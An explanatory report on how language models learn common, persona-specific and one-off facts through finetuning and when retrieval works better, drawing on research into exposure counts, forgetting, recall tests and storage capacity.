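# How language models learn common, persona-specific and one-off facts in finetuning, and when retrieval works better

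## What kinds of fact are at issue, and how can a model be given them?

A language model is a computer program that continues text. It works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. To write, it chooses one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The model calculates these probabilities using numbers called weights, or parameters. To set the weights, a training program runs the model over existing text, compares its predictions with the token that actually comes next, and adjusts the weights slightly to make that token more probable in that position. Training has no separate step for facts. When a text reads "Aberdeen is a port in Scotland", training makes "Scotland" a little more probable after "Aberdeen is a port in", and anything the model can later tell a user about Aberdeen comes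 from a great many such adjustments.

Developers do most of this training in one long first round, called pretraining, on a very large and mixed collection of text. For example, *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a technical report by the Alice AI Team at the Russian company Yandex, describes 17.5 trillion tokens of general pretraining for a model with 80 billion weights. Finetuning is further training of such a model on a smaller, chosen set of text. *From Style to Facts* (Zhao, Awasthi and Haghtalab, 2025) puts the most common finetuning datasets at 10,000 to 100,000 tokens, less than a hundred-millionth of what Yandex used for pretraining. The data may be questions with answers, in which case the model is usually trained to predict only the answers. It may also be plain documents, and finetuning on these with the ordinary next-token objective is called continued pretraining. The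 term applies whether the data is a folder of essays or trillions of tokens. Yandex made its previous model by training the open model Qwen3-235B-A22B on several trillion more tokens.

Full finetuning can change any weight in the model. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) proposed low-rank adaptation, which uses fewer computing resources because it freezes the original weights and trains a small correction to them. Where the original model multiplies its input by a matrix W with d rows and k columns, the adapted model multiplies it by W + BA. B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns, where the rank r is a small number chosen by the developer. In GPT-3, a matrix of 12,288 by 12,288 holds about 151 million numbers; at rank 4, B and A together hold about 98,000. B starts at zero, so the adapted model begins as an exact copy of the original.

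The small size of a LoRA adapter does not appear to prevent it from storing facts from modest amounts of text. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* reports that LoRA matched full finetuning on small and medium-sized datasets and learned less efficiently only once the data exceeded the capacity of the added matrices. In *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* (2026), a one-billion-weight model trained using LoRA of sufficient rank did as well as full continued pretraining, or slightly better, on questions about events before and after its original cutoff date. If a model finetuned with LoRA on a few hundred essays fails to learn a fact, the adapter's size is probably not the first cause to suspect.

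The other way to give a model a fact is to leave its weights unchanged and add the text to its prompt when a question comes in. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020) gave this method its name, usually shortened to RAG. Lewis and colleagues split Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words and turned each into a vector. For every question, their system computed a vector, fetched the few passages whose vectors matched it best, and joined them to the question before the model answered. The researchers also trained the question encoder and the answering model together. The term now covers any system that searches a document store for relevant passages and places them in the prompt, often without training. Lewis and colleagues call the weights parametric memory and the document index non-parametric memory. *The AI Hippocampus*,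 a survey by Jia, Li and colleagues (2026), uses implicit and explicit memory for much the same division. The index's owner can correct it by replacing a document, but the search may fetch the wrong passage.

Closed-book recall means answering from the weights alone, with no document in the prompt. A RAG system can also draw on facts stored in its weights. On one standard set of questions, Lewis and colleagues found that their system answered correctly 11.8% of the time when none of the fetched passages contained the answer. A correct answer from a retrieval system is therefore weak evidence about where the fact came from, so experiments on what finetuning teaches keep documents out of the prompt.

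### A pilot and her essays

Suppose a developer wants a chatbot to speak as an invented harbour pilot in Aberdeen, who boards incoming ships and guides them to their berths. The developer finetunes a model on 200 essays she has written. Some of the essays mention that Aberdeen is in Scotland, sixty mention that she is a pilot, and one gives the date, 14 March 2019, when a yard hauled her boat out of the water and repaired the rudder.

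Common-knowledge facts, such as Aberdeen being in Scotland, appear in many documents in the original training data, and the model can usually recall them before any finetuning. Persona-specific facts are about the person or character the finetuned model will play, for example that the speaker is a pilot. One-off facts, such as the date of a repair, each appear in only one place in the finetuning data, and the model did not know them before finetuning.

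These three labels reflect both how often the original training data stated a fact and how often the finetuning data state it, so they don't form a single scale from common to rare.

| Fact | Original training data | The 200 essays |
|---|---|---|
| Aberdeen is in Scotland | very many statements | several essays |
| Aberdeen's harbour is at the mouth of the River Dee | many statements | 1 essay |
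| The speaker is a harbour pilot | none | 60 essays |
| The yard repaired her rudder on 14 March 2019 | none | 1 essay |

The River Dee and the rudder each appear in one essay, but only the rudder is a one-off fact, because the model has already encountered the Dee many times. "Persona-specific" describes what a fact is about, not how often it is stated. The pilot's profession and the date of her repair are both persona-specific, but the essays repeat her profession and give the date only once. A one-off fact need not be about the pilot. The depth a colleague once measured over a sandbar would also be a one-off fact if only one essay recorded it.

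An exposure is one occasion on which training shows the model a text that states a given fact. Training often runs through the same data several times, so a fact can have more exposures than documents that state it. Three passes over the essays give at least 180 exposures to the pilot's profession and three to the date of the repair. Zhao and colleagues made 40 passes over a set of Wikipedia articles in one experiment. That many passes over the essays would give 40 exposures to the repair date, always in the same sentence. A developer can also add exposures with synthetic documents, in which a language model restates the source material in many forms.

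How often a fact appeared in the original training data is harder to know, and even a widely published fact may be rare or absent there. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* describes a search of the developers' own corpus for web pages that helped to answer their factual test questions. They had never collected 41% of those pages, and their filters had removed another 24%. Including a fact was not enough either. When the developers mixed useful factual pages into a much larger corpus, so that each fact made up a smaller share of it, scores on factual questions failed to rise as expected and sometimes fell.

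The three kinds of fact are a convenient simplification, and the boundaries between them are gradual. *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) describes rare facts as weakly encoded and harder to retrieve, which is a matter of degree. Experimenters usually measure frequency instead of using these labels. *NanoKnow* (2026) counts the pretraining documents that support the answer to each question and sorts the questions into four bins, from 1–5 documents up to 51 or more. A small model's closed-book accuracy more than doubled between the rarest bin and the most frequent. *LUMOS* (2026) compares frequent entities with entities that appear exactly once in the pretraining corpus.

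Counting mentions of an entity can overstate how often a model has seen a particular fact about it, because a document may mention Aberdeen a dozen times without saying that it is in Scotland. *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026) raises this problem about earlier work. *LMEnt* (2025) uses a narrower measure, the number of text chunks that contain both the subject and the answer, but a chunk can contain both without stating how they are related.

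Many researchers avoid the difficulty by inventing their facts. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, argue that training data is so large that exposure to any given fact is nearly impossible to estimate, even with full access to the data. They finetuned models on made-up statements, such as that a drug named Hoibalbali cures a disease named Blue Striped Axzazari. An invented fact's frequency in pretraining is zero or close to it, and the experimenter sets its frequency in finetuning. *Predicting Training Exposure and Response Reliability in a Small Language Model* (2026) recommends controlled finetuning because it separates newly introduced information from what a model may have learned in pretraining. Such experiments are somewhat less realistic, since the pilot's essays would mix new facts with old ones on every page.

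### Four ways to test for a fact

Whether a model has learned the date of the repair depends on how we test it. Four kinds of test recur in the literature, and the repair example can illustrate each.

| Test | Prompt |
|---|---|
| Verbatim completion | The essay's own words, up to "The yard repaired the rudder on" |
| Direct question | "On what date did the yard repair your rudder?" |
| Reworded question | "When did your boat come out of the water because of its steering?" |
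| Use in reasoning | "A neighbour remembers you out fishing in your boat on 14 March 2019. Can that be right?" |

Passing the first test shows verbatim memorisation, the ability to reproduce a training passage word for word. In *FictionalQA*, Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues (2025) measure it by splitting a training text in two and checking whether the model, given the first part, writes the second exactly. They measure factual memorisation separately, with questions about facts that the model has met only in documents. Models finetuned on structured outlines of fictional events soon predicted those outlines almost perfectly, but they improved least on questions about the events. Models finetuned on varied articles and posts about the same events improved more. The comparison is imperfect because the set of outlines was much smaller, so training repeated each outline more often.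 It still shows that a model can recite texts almost perfectly and answer questions about their content poorly.

This happens because next-token training adjusts the probability of a token after a particular run of text. A completion prompt repeats the text after which training made the date probable. A direct question provides different text, so the model produces the date only if training has also linked it to the boat, the yard and the rudder in some more general way. Rewording moves the prompt even further from the training text and may reverse the essay's order, as when a question gives the date and asks what happened on it. Models trained on statements of the form "A is B" often cannot answer questions that start from B, a weakness known as the reversal curse.

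Reasoning also requires the model to recall a fact without being prompted, since the question about the neighbour never mentions a repair. Zhao and colleagues tested this with facts such as an invented High Commissioner having met 107 Australian parliamentarians. Their reasoning question asked how many meetings a diplomat in a similar post should aim for. They kept only tasks that the model solved five times out of five when the information was in its prompt. After finetuning, performance on reasoning was still relatively low, even for facts that the models could produce when asked directly. Zhao and colleagues suspect that the reversal curse and a "random access" limit, meaning difficulty recalling a fact from the middle of a long training document, are together responsible, but their experiments did not isolate the cause.

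*Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?* (O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues, 2026) measures the gap between stating a fact and using it. One of its invented facts is that Zorvathine is a metal that melts when cooled below −10 °C. Recall and paraphrase questions ask what the metal does. Others ask how to make solid Zorvathine liquid, or whether a Zorvathine vessel would stay solid while holding liquid nitrogen. Strict grading requires the right conclusion (the vessel would melt), while lenient grading also accepts an answer that only states the relevant fact. After finetuning on a single repeated statement of each fact, lenient scores were 26 to 28 percentage points higher than strict ones. The questions were fair, since under lenient grading the original model got 4% of them right without the fact and 91% with the fact in its prompt.

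Davidson and colleagues followed four families of open models through finetuning and found that they could judge a proposed answer correctly before they could generate it. Judging is easier because a yes-or-no answer needs only a choice between two tokens, whereas an unfamiliar name has to be generated token by token, with a chance of error at each step. Multiple-choice tests may overstate a model's knowledge for another reason too. When Kirchenbauer and colleagues finetuned models on documents about some fictional events, scores rose almost as much on questions about held-out events. Part of the gain must have come from the style and general pattern of the documents, or from overlap between the supposedly separate events.

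A wrong answer does not prove that a model lacks the fact. When asked how old the poet Lermontov was, an experimental model in *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* gave the right age, 26. When the prompt included an example that gave Pushkin's year of birth, the model answered the same question with 1814, Lermontov's year of birth. O'Neill and colleagues studied forgetting, in which later training makes a model lose answers it previously gave correctly. They taught a model twenty facts in sequence and collected 54 instances in which it now failed every question about an earlier fact. Yet the log-probability of a plain statement of that fact had kept a median of 69% of its original rise. In 225 of the 327 wrong answers, the model used material from a fact it had learned later. O'Neill and colleagues interpret this as lost access rather than erasure, but caution that they did not show that anyone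 could recover the forgotten answers.

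## What does a single exposure to a fact change in the model?

Suppose finetuning has reached the words "The yard repaired the rudder on 14 March 2019" in the pilot's essay about her rudder. At each position, the training program computes a loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that comes next. If the model gives "14" a probability of 0.02, then "March" 0.1 and "2019" 0.05, the whole date has a probability of 0.0001 and a loss of about 9.2 nats. Adding one nat to a log-probability multiplies the probability by e, or about 2.7.

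### One training step

The model's final layer gives every token in its vocabulary a score, and a formula called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The training program calculates the gradient, which is how much the loss would change if each number in the model moved slightly. *Memory Dial* (Zhang and Emami, 2026) shows that the gradient for a token's score equals the token's probability, minus 1 if the token is the correct one. For "14", the correct token, that is 0.02 − 1 = −0.98, and for a wrong token with a probability of 0.3 it is 0.3. Training moves against the gradient, so it pushes the score of "14" up hard and pushes each wrong token's score down in proportion to its probability. If the model had already given "14" a probability of 0.99, the upward push would have been only 0.01. A sentence that the model already predicts well therefore changes the weights very little.

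Backpropagation carries this error from the output back through the layers and works out a change for every weight. For a matrix W that multiplies an input vector x, a plain gradient step is

W_new = W − η δ xᵀ

where η is the learning rate, a small number that sets the size of the step, and δ is the error arriving from the layers above. If the same matrix later receives another vector y, its output differs from before by −η δ (x · y). This is the correction for the rudder sentence again, scaled by the similarity between the new input and the old one. If both vectors have length 1 and their inner product is 0.3, this layer supplies 30% of the shift it would supply for the original sentence. This is why a prompt that repeats the essay's own words gets most of the correction, while a reworded question usually gets less.

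*The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited* (2022) applies the same reasoning to a whole training run. It shows that any linear layer trained by gradient descent can be written as a function of its training data. In effect, the layer compares a new input with every training input and adds up the matching corrections. The correction for the repair date is stored in the same matrices as the corrections for every other sentence, and later sentences can strengthen it or partly cancel it.

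In practice, training averages the gradient over a batch of texts, so the three tokens of the date share a step with thousands of other tokens, or millions in pretraining. Most optimisers also use momentum, which mixes the current gradient with those of recent steps, so the effect of one sentence spreads over several updates.

### Feed-forward layers as key-value stores

Most of a language model's weights are in its feed-forward layers. A transformer, the design behind most current language models, alternates these with attention layers. Attention moves information between positions in the text, and a feed-forward layer then processes each position separately. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, proposed reading the feed-forward computation as a lookup:

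FF(x) = f(x · Kᵀ) · V

Each row of the matrix K is a key. The dot product of the input with each key measures how well the two match, and f sets negative results to zero. Each row of V is a value, and the layer's output is the sum of the values, each weighted by the result for its key.

Geva and colleagues studied what the keys respond to in a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text, with 4,096 keys in each layer. They sampled ten keys per layer, collected the 25 training passages that activated each one most strongly, and asked graduate students to look for patterns in the passages. The students found at least one pattern for every sampled key. Keys in the lower layers mostly responded to surface features, such as text ending in the word "substitutes", while many in the upper layers responded to topics, such as television shows.

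The evidence about values is weaker. In the upper layers, a value's top-ranked token matched the next token in the passage that most strongly activated its key up to 3.5% of the time. This is far above the 0.0004% expected by chance, but most values showed no such match. A typical input also activated hundreds of keys per layer, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top prediction differed from the top prediction of every individual value, so a fact in such a model is unlikely to be one key paired with one value.

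These experiments concerned patterns in text more than facts. Three years later, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, followed the recall of individual facts through two models, GPT-2 and GPT-J. They used prompts that the models completed correctly, such as "Beats Music is owned by", which should continue with "Apple". By switching off parts of the computation, they identified three stages:

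1. In the early layers, the model builds up a representation of the subject at the subject's last token, containing many things associated with it.
2. Information about the relation ("is owned by") moves to the last position in the prompt.
3. In the upper layers, attention at that position picks the one relevant attribute out of the subject's representation.

Feed-forward layers are probably the main store of what the model knows about a subject, but not the only one. Switching off early feed-forward layers in GPT-2 cut the share of subject-related words in the subject's representation by about 88%, while switching off attention layers cut it by less than 30%. But in 30% of the cases where GPT-2's attention extracted the answer, an attention head also held the link between subject and answer in its own weights. Geva and colleagues also cite work in which researchers changed a fact by editing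 layers other than those where it seemed to be stored.

*Backward Lens* (2024) translates gradients into vocabulary tokens to show what a training step writes to this store. In one example, training pushes a model to continue "Lionel Messi plays for" with "Paris". The gradient for the first feed-forward matrix, which holds the keys, imprints the layer's input, which here corresponds to the token "team". The gradient for the second matrix, which holds the values, shifts them towards the representation of "Paris". A single exposure thus makes the keys slightly more responsive to inputs like the training sentence and moves the values slightly towards the token that followed.

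### The jump and the decay

Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) measured how large this change is and how long it lasts in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* They resumed the pretraining of OLMo, an open model whose developers had published its intermediate versions and the exact order of its data, and inserted 120 passages about invented entities, such as the fortieth government of Mars. Forty passages appeared once, another 40 appeared ten times in identical form, 100 steps apart, and the last 40 appeared ten times in different wordings. Ordinary pretraining then continued for 1,500 steps.

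After each training step, the researchers measured the log-probability of short target phrases in 1,800 test sentences. Some sentences came word for word from the passages, some were paraphrases, and some required combining several statements. For all three kinds, the log-probability jumped when the model trained on the passage, peaked a few steps later because of momentum, and then declined until the next exposure. The jump was largest for verbatim sentences and smallest for those that required combining statements. It was also largest at the first exposure and roughly constant after that.

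A model with 7 billion weights showed larger jumps than one with 1 billion, but more pretraining did not make the jumps larger. Chang and colleagues suggest that models trained on more data know more facts because more facts appeared often enough in their training data to be learned, not because the models learn each fact faster.

In the paper's account, this decay explains why models know rare facts poorly. If a fact returns before the last gain has gone, the gains build up until the fact is probable enough to appear in the model's output. If the gain disappears before the fact returns, each exposure starts from nothing, however long training lasts. The paper calls the longest interval that still allows accumulation the learnability threshold. For the 7-billion-weight model, it estimates that gains vanish after about 70 billion to 1.1 trillion tokens, depending on the type of test and the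 stage of pretraining. If the threshold were 105 billion tokens, one of the middle estimates, an evenly spaced fact would need about 14 mentions in a corpus of 1.5 trillion tokens for its gains to accumulate at all.

That explanation is plausible, but the experiment did not test it directly. The repeated passages all reappeared after 100 steps, so the experiment included no interval near the threshold, and the estimates come from extending a fitted line far beyond the 1,500 steps measured. Chang and colleagues also did not have the model generate answers, so they could not say what log-probability is high enough for it to produce a correct one.

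### A toy calculation

The following numbers are invented to show how jumps and decay combine. Assume that every exposure adds 1 nat to the log-probability of the repair date, and that the gain shrinks by a factor of e every 1,000 training steps. After one exposure and 5,000 further steps, the remaining gain is

e⁻⁵ ≈ 0.007 nats

which makes the date less than 1% more probable than it was at the start. Now assume that some essay restates the date every 200 steps. Just after an exposure, the total is the newest gain plus what is left of all the earlier ones:

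1 + e⁻⁰·² + e⁻⁰·⁴ + … = 1 / (1 − e⁻⁰·²) ≈ 5.5 nats

The total falls to about 4.5 nats before the next exposure restores it. A date that began with a probability of 0.0001 would reach about 0.025, but the model might still assign a higher probability to another answer.

Measured forgetting has a different shape from the toy curve. Chang and colleagues call it a power law, but they fit a straight line against the logarithm of time. Their larger model lost between 14 and 26 percentage points of its original gain on the passages with each tenfold increase in steps since the peak. The table compares the toy curve with their line for verbatim sentences from passages shown ten times, halfway through their range of checkpoints. The last two rows of the fitted column are extrapolations.

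| Steps since the last peak | Gain left, toy exponential | Gain left, fitted line |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99% | 85% |
| 100 | 90% | 60% |
| 1,000 | 37% | 35% |
| 5,000 | 0.7% | 17% |
| 25,000 | practically 0% | 0% |

The measured gain falls faster at first and then much more slowly. The fitted line must eventually reach zero, but it is less clear whether the gain will.

Later work makes a complete loss look less likely. In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) repeated an official 50-billion-token training stage of OLMo 2 1B. They made 7,814 pairs of similar documents and randomly chose one from each pair to insert into the training data. They compared the result with the developers' own run, which used the same data in the same order without the insertions. Documents inserted in the first 4,000 of the 23,852 updates still had up to 21% of their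 measured peak gain at the end, whereas the toy curve would have left essentially nothing. However, the learning rate fell to zero during this stage, which probably slowed the forgetting.

The same experiment supports the toy assumption that gains add up. For scientific papers inserted up to 32 times, the effect grew almost in proportion to the number of exposures. On average, one exposure raised the log-probability of a new document by 0.0221 nats per token, about 2%. But scientific papers that were never inserted gained 0.0421 nats per token, apparently because the altered run had trained on similar papers. The comparison run matters because someone who only compared the model before and after training could mistake this general shift for memory of a particular document.

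Decay matters less for the pilot's chatbot than for pretraining. With eight essays per batch, one pass over her 200 essays takes 25 steps, and three passes take 75. Under the toy assumptions, the repair date has gained about 2.9 nats by the end, out of the 3 it would have gained without decay. Training then stops, so the gain doesn't erode unless the developer finetunes the model again. But 2.9 nats raises a probability of 0.0001 only to about 0.002. A one-off fact in a small finetuning set is hard to learn mainly because it gets too few jumps, rather than because the model forgets between them.

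The size of each jump depends on the training settings. When Chang and colleagues reduced the batch from 2,048 sequences to 128, the jumps were larger and the gains faded sooner. Finetuning generally uses small batches too, so a single exposure can have a much larger immediate effect than in pretraining.

### Traces and usable answers

A trace is any rise in the probability of a fact's text above what it would have been without the exposure. To give a usable answer, the model must also rank the right tokens above every alternative, in response to a question whose wording may never have appeared in training. A gain of one nat in log-probability raises the repair date's probability from 1 in 10,000 to 2.7 in 10,000. A researcher with access to the model's probabilities can measure that difference, but a user who asks for the date will almost certainly get the same wrong answer as before.

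In *Recognition, recall, and retention of few-shot memories in large language models*, Orhan (2023) tested both recognition and recall in 19 models, with up to 13 billion weights, after finetuning them on 600 sentences from blog posts too recent to have been in their pretraining data. A model passed the recognition test if it assigned a lower loss to a sentence it had trained on than to one it had not. In the recall test, it received the first half of a sentence and had to write the second half.

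After one exposure, almost all the models scored very high on recognition, even when the unseen sentence differed from the seen one by a single word, such as "duty" in place of "obligation". None came close to perfect recall. After three exposures, most models could complete the sentences almost perfectly. Orhan then trained one of them, GPT-J, on unrelated news sentences. Recall dropped sharply over roughly the first ten updates and then declined slowly. Even after 100,000 updates, the model could still complete some of the original sentences, and recognition lasted better than recall.

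Three exposures would be enough for the repair date if the results carried over directly, but they might not. Orhan searched for the learning rates and batch sizes that gave the best memory, and a developer who also cares about the model's other abilities may not want to use them. The recall test also prompted the model with the sentences' own opening words, so it measured only verbatim memorisation.

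Even recognition is much harder in a large training run. When Banaei and colleagues tried to tell inserted documents from held-out ones without a second model for comparison, their methods scored within 0.07 of chance, where chance is 0.5 and a perfect score is 1. Comparing each document's probability with its probability under the model from the unaltered run raised the score to 0.767. But at a cut-off that wrongly flagged only 1% of the held-out documents, this comparison identified just 3.8% of the inserted ones. The trace became clear only when the researchers pooled documents, and 13 pairs of documents were then enough to show with reasonable confidence that the model had trained on the collection. After the developers' standard instruction tuning and reinforcement learning, 89% of the effect remained.

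*Memory Dial* offers weaker evidence of the same kind. Zhang and Emami add a second term to the training loss that rewards confident predictions, and a setting from 0 to 1 controls its weight. On sequences that occurred exactly once in the training data, the loss on the closing tokens was 3.42 with the term switched off and 2.94 at a setting of 0.6. This suggests that how much a model retains from a single occurrence can depend on the training objective. However, the test compared models trained with different settings and had no unseen sequences as a control, so some of the difference may reflect better prediction of text in general.

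A trace can also outlast a usable answer, as it did for the forgotten facts in the experiments by O'Neill and colleagues.

### Training on one fact until the model can answer

A developer could repeat the sentence until the model can answer with the fact. *Can Language Models Learn While They Think?* (Saka, 2026) tested this on Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion weights, using 30 altered facts from the CounterFact dataset. Each update trained the model on the text of one fact. It could change only the output matrices of the feed-forward layers in the last quarter of the model, which the key-value account treats as the values.

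| Training on the fact | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 0.03 |
| One step | 0.03 |
| 20 passes, reworded question | 0.50 |
| 20 passes, verbatim question | 1.00 |
| None, but with the fact in the prompt (reworded question) | 0.83 |

The one-step test used a tenth of the learning rate used for the 20 passes, so the comparison is somewhat unfair. But when Saka took a single step at the higher rate on 100 facts, the score was 0.02 both with and without the update.

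The prompt format also affected how many questions the model answered. After Saka wrote 100 facts into a larger model, Qwen3.8-27B, it answered 78% of reworded questions in the plain question-and-answer format used for training, but only 30% of the same questions in its normal chat format. With the facts in the prompt, it answered 80% in the chat format, so the low score was not due to the questions themselves.

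Saka's explanation is that a few gradient steps on late layers do not link a key to a value. Training only the output matrices of those layers may be part of the reason, because it left every key unchanged, as well as the early layers where models seem to assemble what they know about a subject. But training the output matrices in 60% of the layers reduced the score on reworded questions from 0.50 to 0.37. Finetuning that also changes the keys could do better, but this experiment does not show by how much.

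In another of Saka's tests, Qwen3-8B could perfectly recite a rule about sets of three whole numbers after 20 passes over its text. But when asked to use the rule to classify new examples, it did no better than chance.

The repetition also harmed the model. Saka wrote the 30 facts into Qwen3-4B one after another, with 20 passes each. At the end, the model answered only 23% of the reworded questions, and its score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, had fallen from 0.865 to 0.485. Much of this drop came from a change in format, because 94 of 200 solutions lacked the marker that is supposed to introduce the final answer. When answers without the marker were accepted, the score still fell from 0.86 to 0.72, so the model had also become worse at mathematics. Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, barely changed.

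The weights that Saka trained had moved by less than half a percent, so a small change was enough to cause the damage. In a separate experiment, Saka taught Qwen3-8B a rule without training on the rule's text. The model first judged examples with the rule in its prompt, and was then trained to make the same judgements without the prompt. This moved the weights further than training on the 30 facts had, but lowered its GSM8K score by at most 1.5 points. Saka attributes the difference to the training objective, because repeating a sentence trains the output layers to produce that sentence, and the model uses the same layers to produce everything else it writes.

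## How often must a fact appear before the model can recall it?

Estimates range from a handful of exposures to several thousand. Most of the models in Orhan's experiment could complete a sentence after three exposures to it. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (Gu, Lyu and colleagues, 2025), a small model could state almost none of the facts about a set of invented people after about 3,000 exposures to each person's biography. The experiments differ in the test, the size of the model and the other text in the training data, all of which affect how many exposures are needed.

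### Repeated text and repeated facts

The oldest detailed measurements are of how well models recall exact text, rather than facts. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022) studied the GPT-Neo models, which have between 125 million and 6 billion weights and were trained on the Pile, a public dataset that repeats many passages. The researchers sampled sequences that appear between 2 and 900 times in the Pile, gave the model the beginning of each, and checked whether it wrote the next 50 tokens exactly.

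The share of sequences that the models could complete rose with the logarithm of the number of copies, so each doubling added roughly the same number of percentage points. The models rarely reproduced sequences with only a few copies. A tenfold increase in model size added about 19 points. Longer prompts also helped. The largest model completed 33% of the sequences after a 50-token prompt and 65% after a 450-token prompt.

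Some text, such as a list of consecutive numbers, is easy to continue without having seen it. As a control, Carlini and colleagues gave the same prompts to GPT-2, which had trained on different data. It completed about 6% of the sequences, against 40% for a GPT-Neo model of similar size, so GPT-Neo completed most of its sequences from memory. These percentages are not typical of the Pile, because the researchers oversampled heavily copied text.

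Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining*, found that OLMo-7B was also more likely to recall facts that appeared more often in its training data. They tested versions of the model saved during training on 1,197 facts, such as the capital of France, in 12 languages. They estimated each fact's frequency by counting the training documents that contained both its subject and its answer. After 1.7 trillion tokens of training, the correlation between the logarithm of this count and the probability of a correct answer was 0.93. The correlation was weak after 41 billion tokens but strong after 125 billion. Accuracy in English reached about 80% after 209 billion tokens and hardly rose after that.

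Liu and colleagues also looked for the document count that best separated the facts the model recalled from those it did not. For English, it was 108 documents. This cut-off classified 82% of the facts correctly, but the model recalled about 80% of them, so guessing that it recalled every fact would have done almost as well. The reported error counts also imply that the model got about 200 facts wrong even though each appeared in at least 108 documents. The cut-off is therefore not the number of documents a model needs to learn a fact.

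The best cut-off was 12 documents in Spanish and 3,485 in Arabic. Part of the difference comes from the counting method, because names like "France" and "Paris" are spelled the same in several languages, so a count for one language includes documents in others. The model could also answer some questions in other languages because it had learned the facts in English.

If the logarithmic relationship also holds in finetuning, a second essay about the pilot's rudder should help more than a sixty-first mention of her profession, because the second essay doubles the number of essays about the rudder. But neither study tested this. Both looked at existing training data, in which frequent facts also tend to be about famous subjects and to appear in many kinds of document.

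### Recognition and recall

A model may need fewer exposures to recognise a fact than to recall it. Davidson and colleagues finetuned eight models on 150 invented facts, each stated in ten differently worded sentences. All eight learned to judge answers before they could produce them. For a period, a model judged answers far better than chance but could produce almost none of them.

The gap usually closed with further training, and faster in larger models. It never closed in the smallest Phi-4 model, which has 3.8 billion weights. The training loss fell smoothly throughout, so a developer watching only the loss could not tell whether the model could produce answers yet.

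Davidson and colleagues then looked for the same pattern in large commercial models, whose training data they could not see. They asked about share prices, basketball scores and winning lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024, assuming that the web covers share prices most and lottery numbers least. The models often could neither produce an answer nor tell whether a given answer was correct for the oldest and least covered events. They could judge answers but not produce them for somewhat better-covered events, and could do both for the best-covered events. For basketball games from around 2013, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 produced the right score half the time, accepted a correct score 80% of the time and rejected an incorrect one 88% of the time.

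This is weaker evidence than the finetuning experiment, because the researchers inferred coverage from the topic and the year instead of counting documents. The answers also differ in difficulty. The model must get all of a winning lottery draw's unrelated numbers right, so a draw would be harder to recall than a share price even with equal coverage.

After finetuning, the pilot's chatbot could therefore confirm a fact but fail to recall it. It may give the wrong date when a user asks when the yard repaired the rudder, but correctly say yes when asked whether it was 14 March 2019.

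### Storage capacity

A model might also fail to learn a fact because it has run out of capacity, which researchers measure in bits. A fact with n equally likely answers takes log₂ n bits to record, so one with 1,024 possible answers takes ten bits. Gu and colleagues cite experiments by Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li, who trained models on invented biographies and found that the models could store about two bits per weight.

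Suppose the pilot's 200 essays contain 1,000 one-off facts, each as hard to guess as a date within a known 20-year period. Twenty years have 7,305 days, so each fact holds log₂ 7,305, or about 12.8, bits.

| | Bits |
|---|---|
| One date within 20 years | 12.8 |
| 1,000 such facts | about 13,000 |
| Capacity of a rank-4 LoRA correction to one GPT-3 matrix | about 197,000 |
| Capacity of a model with 8 billion weights | 16 billion |

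The facts would fill less than a millionth of the model's capacity, and even the correction to a single matrix could hold them 15 times over. This calculation is optimistic in some ways. The figure of two bits per weight comes from pretraining, and an adapter may store less. A pretrained model also already uses much of its capacity, and it has to store the link between each question and its answer as well as the answer itself. But even if each fact took a hundred times as much space, all 1,000 would fit in less than 0.01% of the model's capacity, so the number of exposures limits what the model learns from a small finetuning set long before capacity does.

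### The plateau before recall

Even when a model has plenty of capacity, its recall of a fact does not improve steadily from the first exposure. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 44 million weights from scratch on biographies of 64,000 invented people. Each biography gave six facts, including a birthplace, a university and an employer, in newly chosen wording and random order. They tested the model on sentence patterns it had never seen used for that person, so it could not succeed by memorising sentences word for word.

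Training went through three phases:

1. The model quickly learned what kinds of answer to expect. After "was born in", for example, it gave suitable probabilities to the cities in the data, but they were the same for everyone.
2. Performance then stayed flat at the level of a model that knows these general frequencies and nothing about any individual.
3. Finally, the model began to link people to their own birthplaces, employers and so on, and recall improved.

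The whole run included an average of 32 biographies per person. Given the number of possible values for each fact, the six facts about a person take up about 59 bits, or about 3.8 million bits for the whole population. At two bits per weight, the model could store 88 million bits, so lack of space cannot explain the flat period.

The length of the plateau grew almost in proportion to the number of people. With twice as many people, each one appeared half as often, so the number of exposures per person before recall began must have stayed roughly constant.

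Zucchet and colleagues attribute the plateau to attention. To learn that a person was born in Shanghai, the model has to connect the error at "Shanghai" with the person's name, and it can do this efficiently only once attention links the two positions. To test this, they trained a new model from the start using the attention patterns of a copy that had already trained for longer. When the patterns came from after the plateau, the new model had no plateau.

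This also explains a benefit of uneven data. If a few people appear very often, the model can develop the necessary attention patterns on them and then use the same patterns for everyone else. Zucchet and colleagues ranked the people and made the probability of choosing person number i proportional to

i^(−α)

where α = 0 gives everyone the same frequency and larger values favour the people at the top of the list. Values of α between 0.6 and 0.8 gave the shortest plateau. But once the plateau was over, the rarely mentioned people held back total recall, and equal frequencies worked better.

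The researchers got the benefits of both by training first on a subset of the people and then on everyone. With 128,000 people, this reached 94.9% accuracy. To check that the gain did not come merely from having fewer people to learn, they trained another model on only 83,000 of them. It scored 97.7% on those people, equivalent to 63.3% accuracy across all 128,000.

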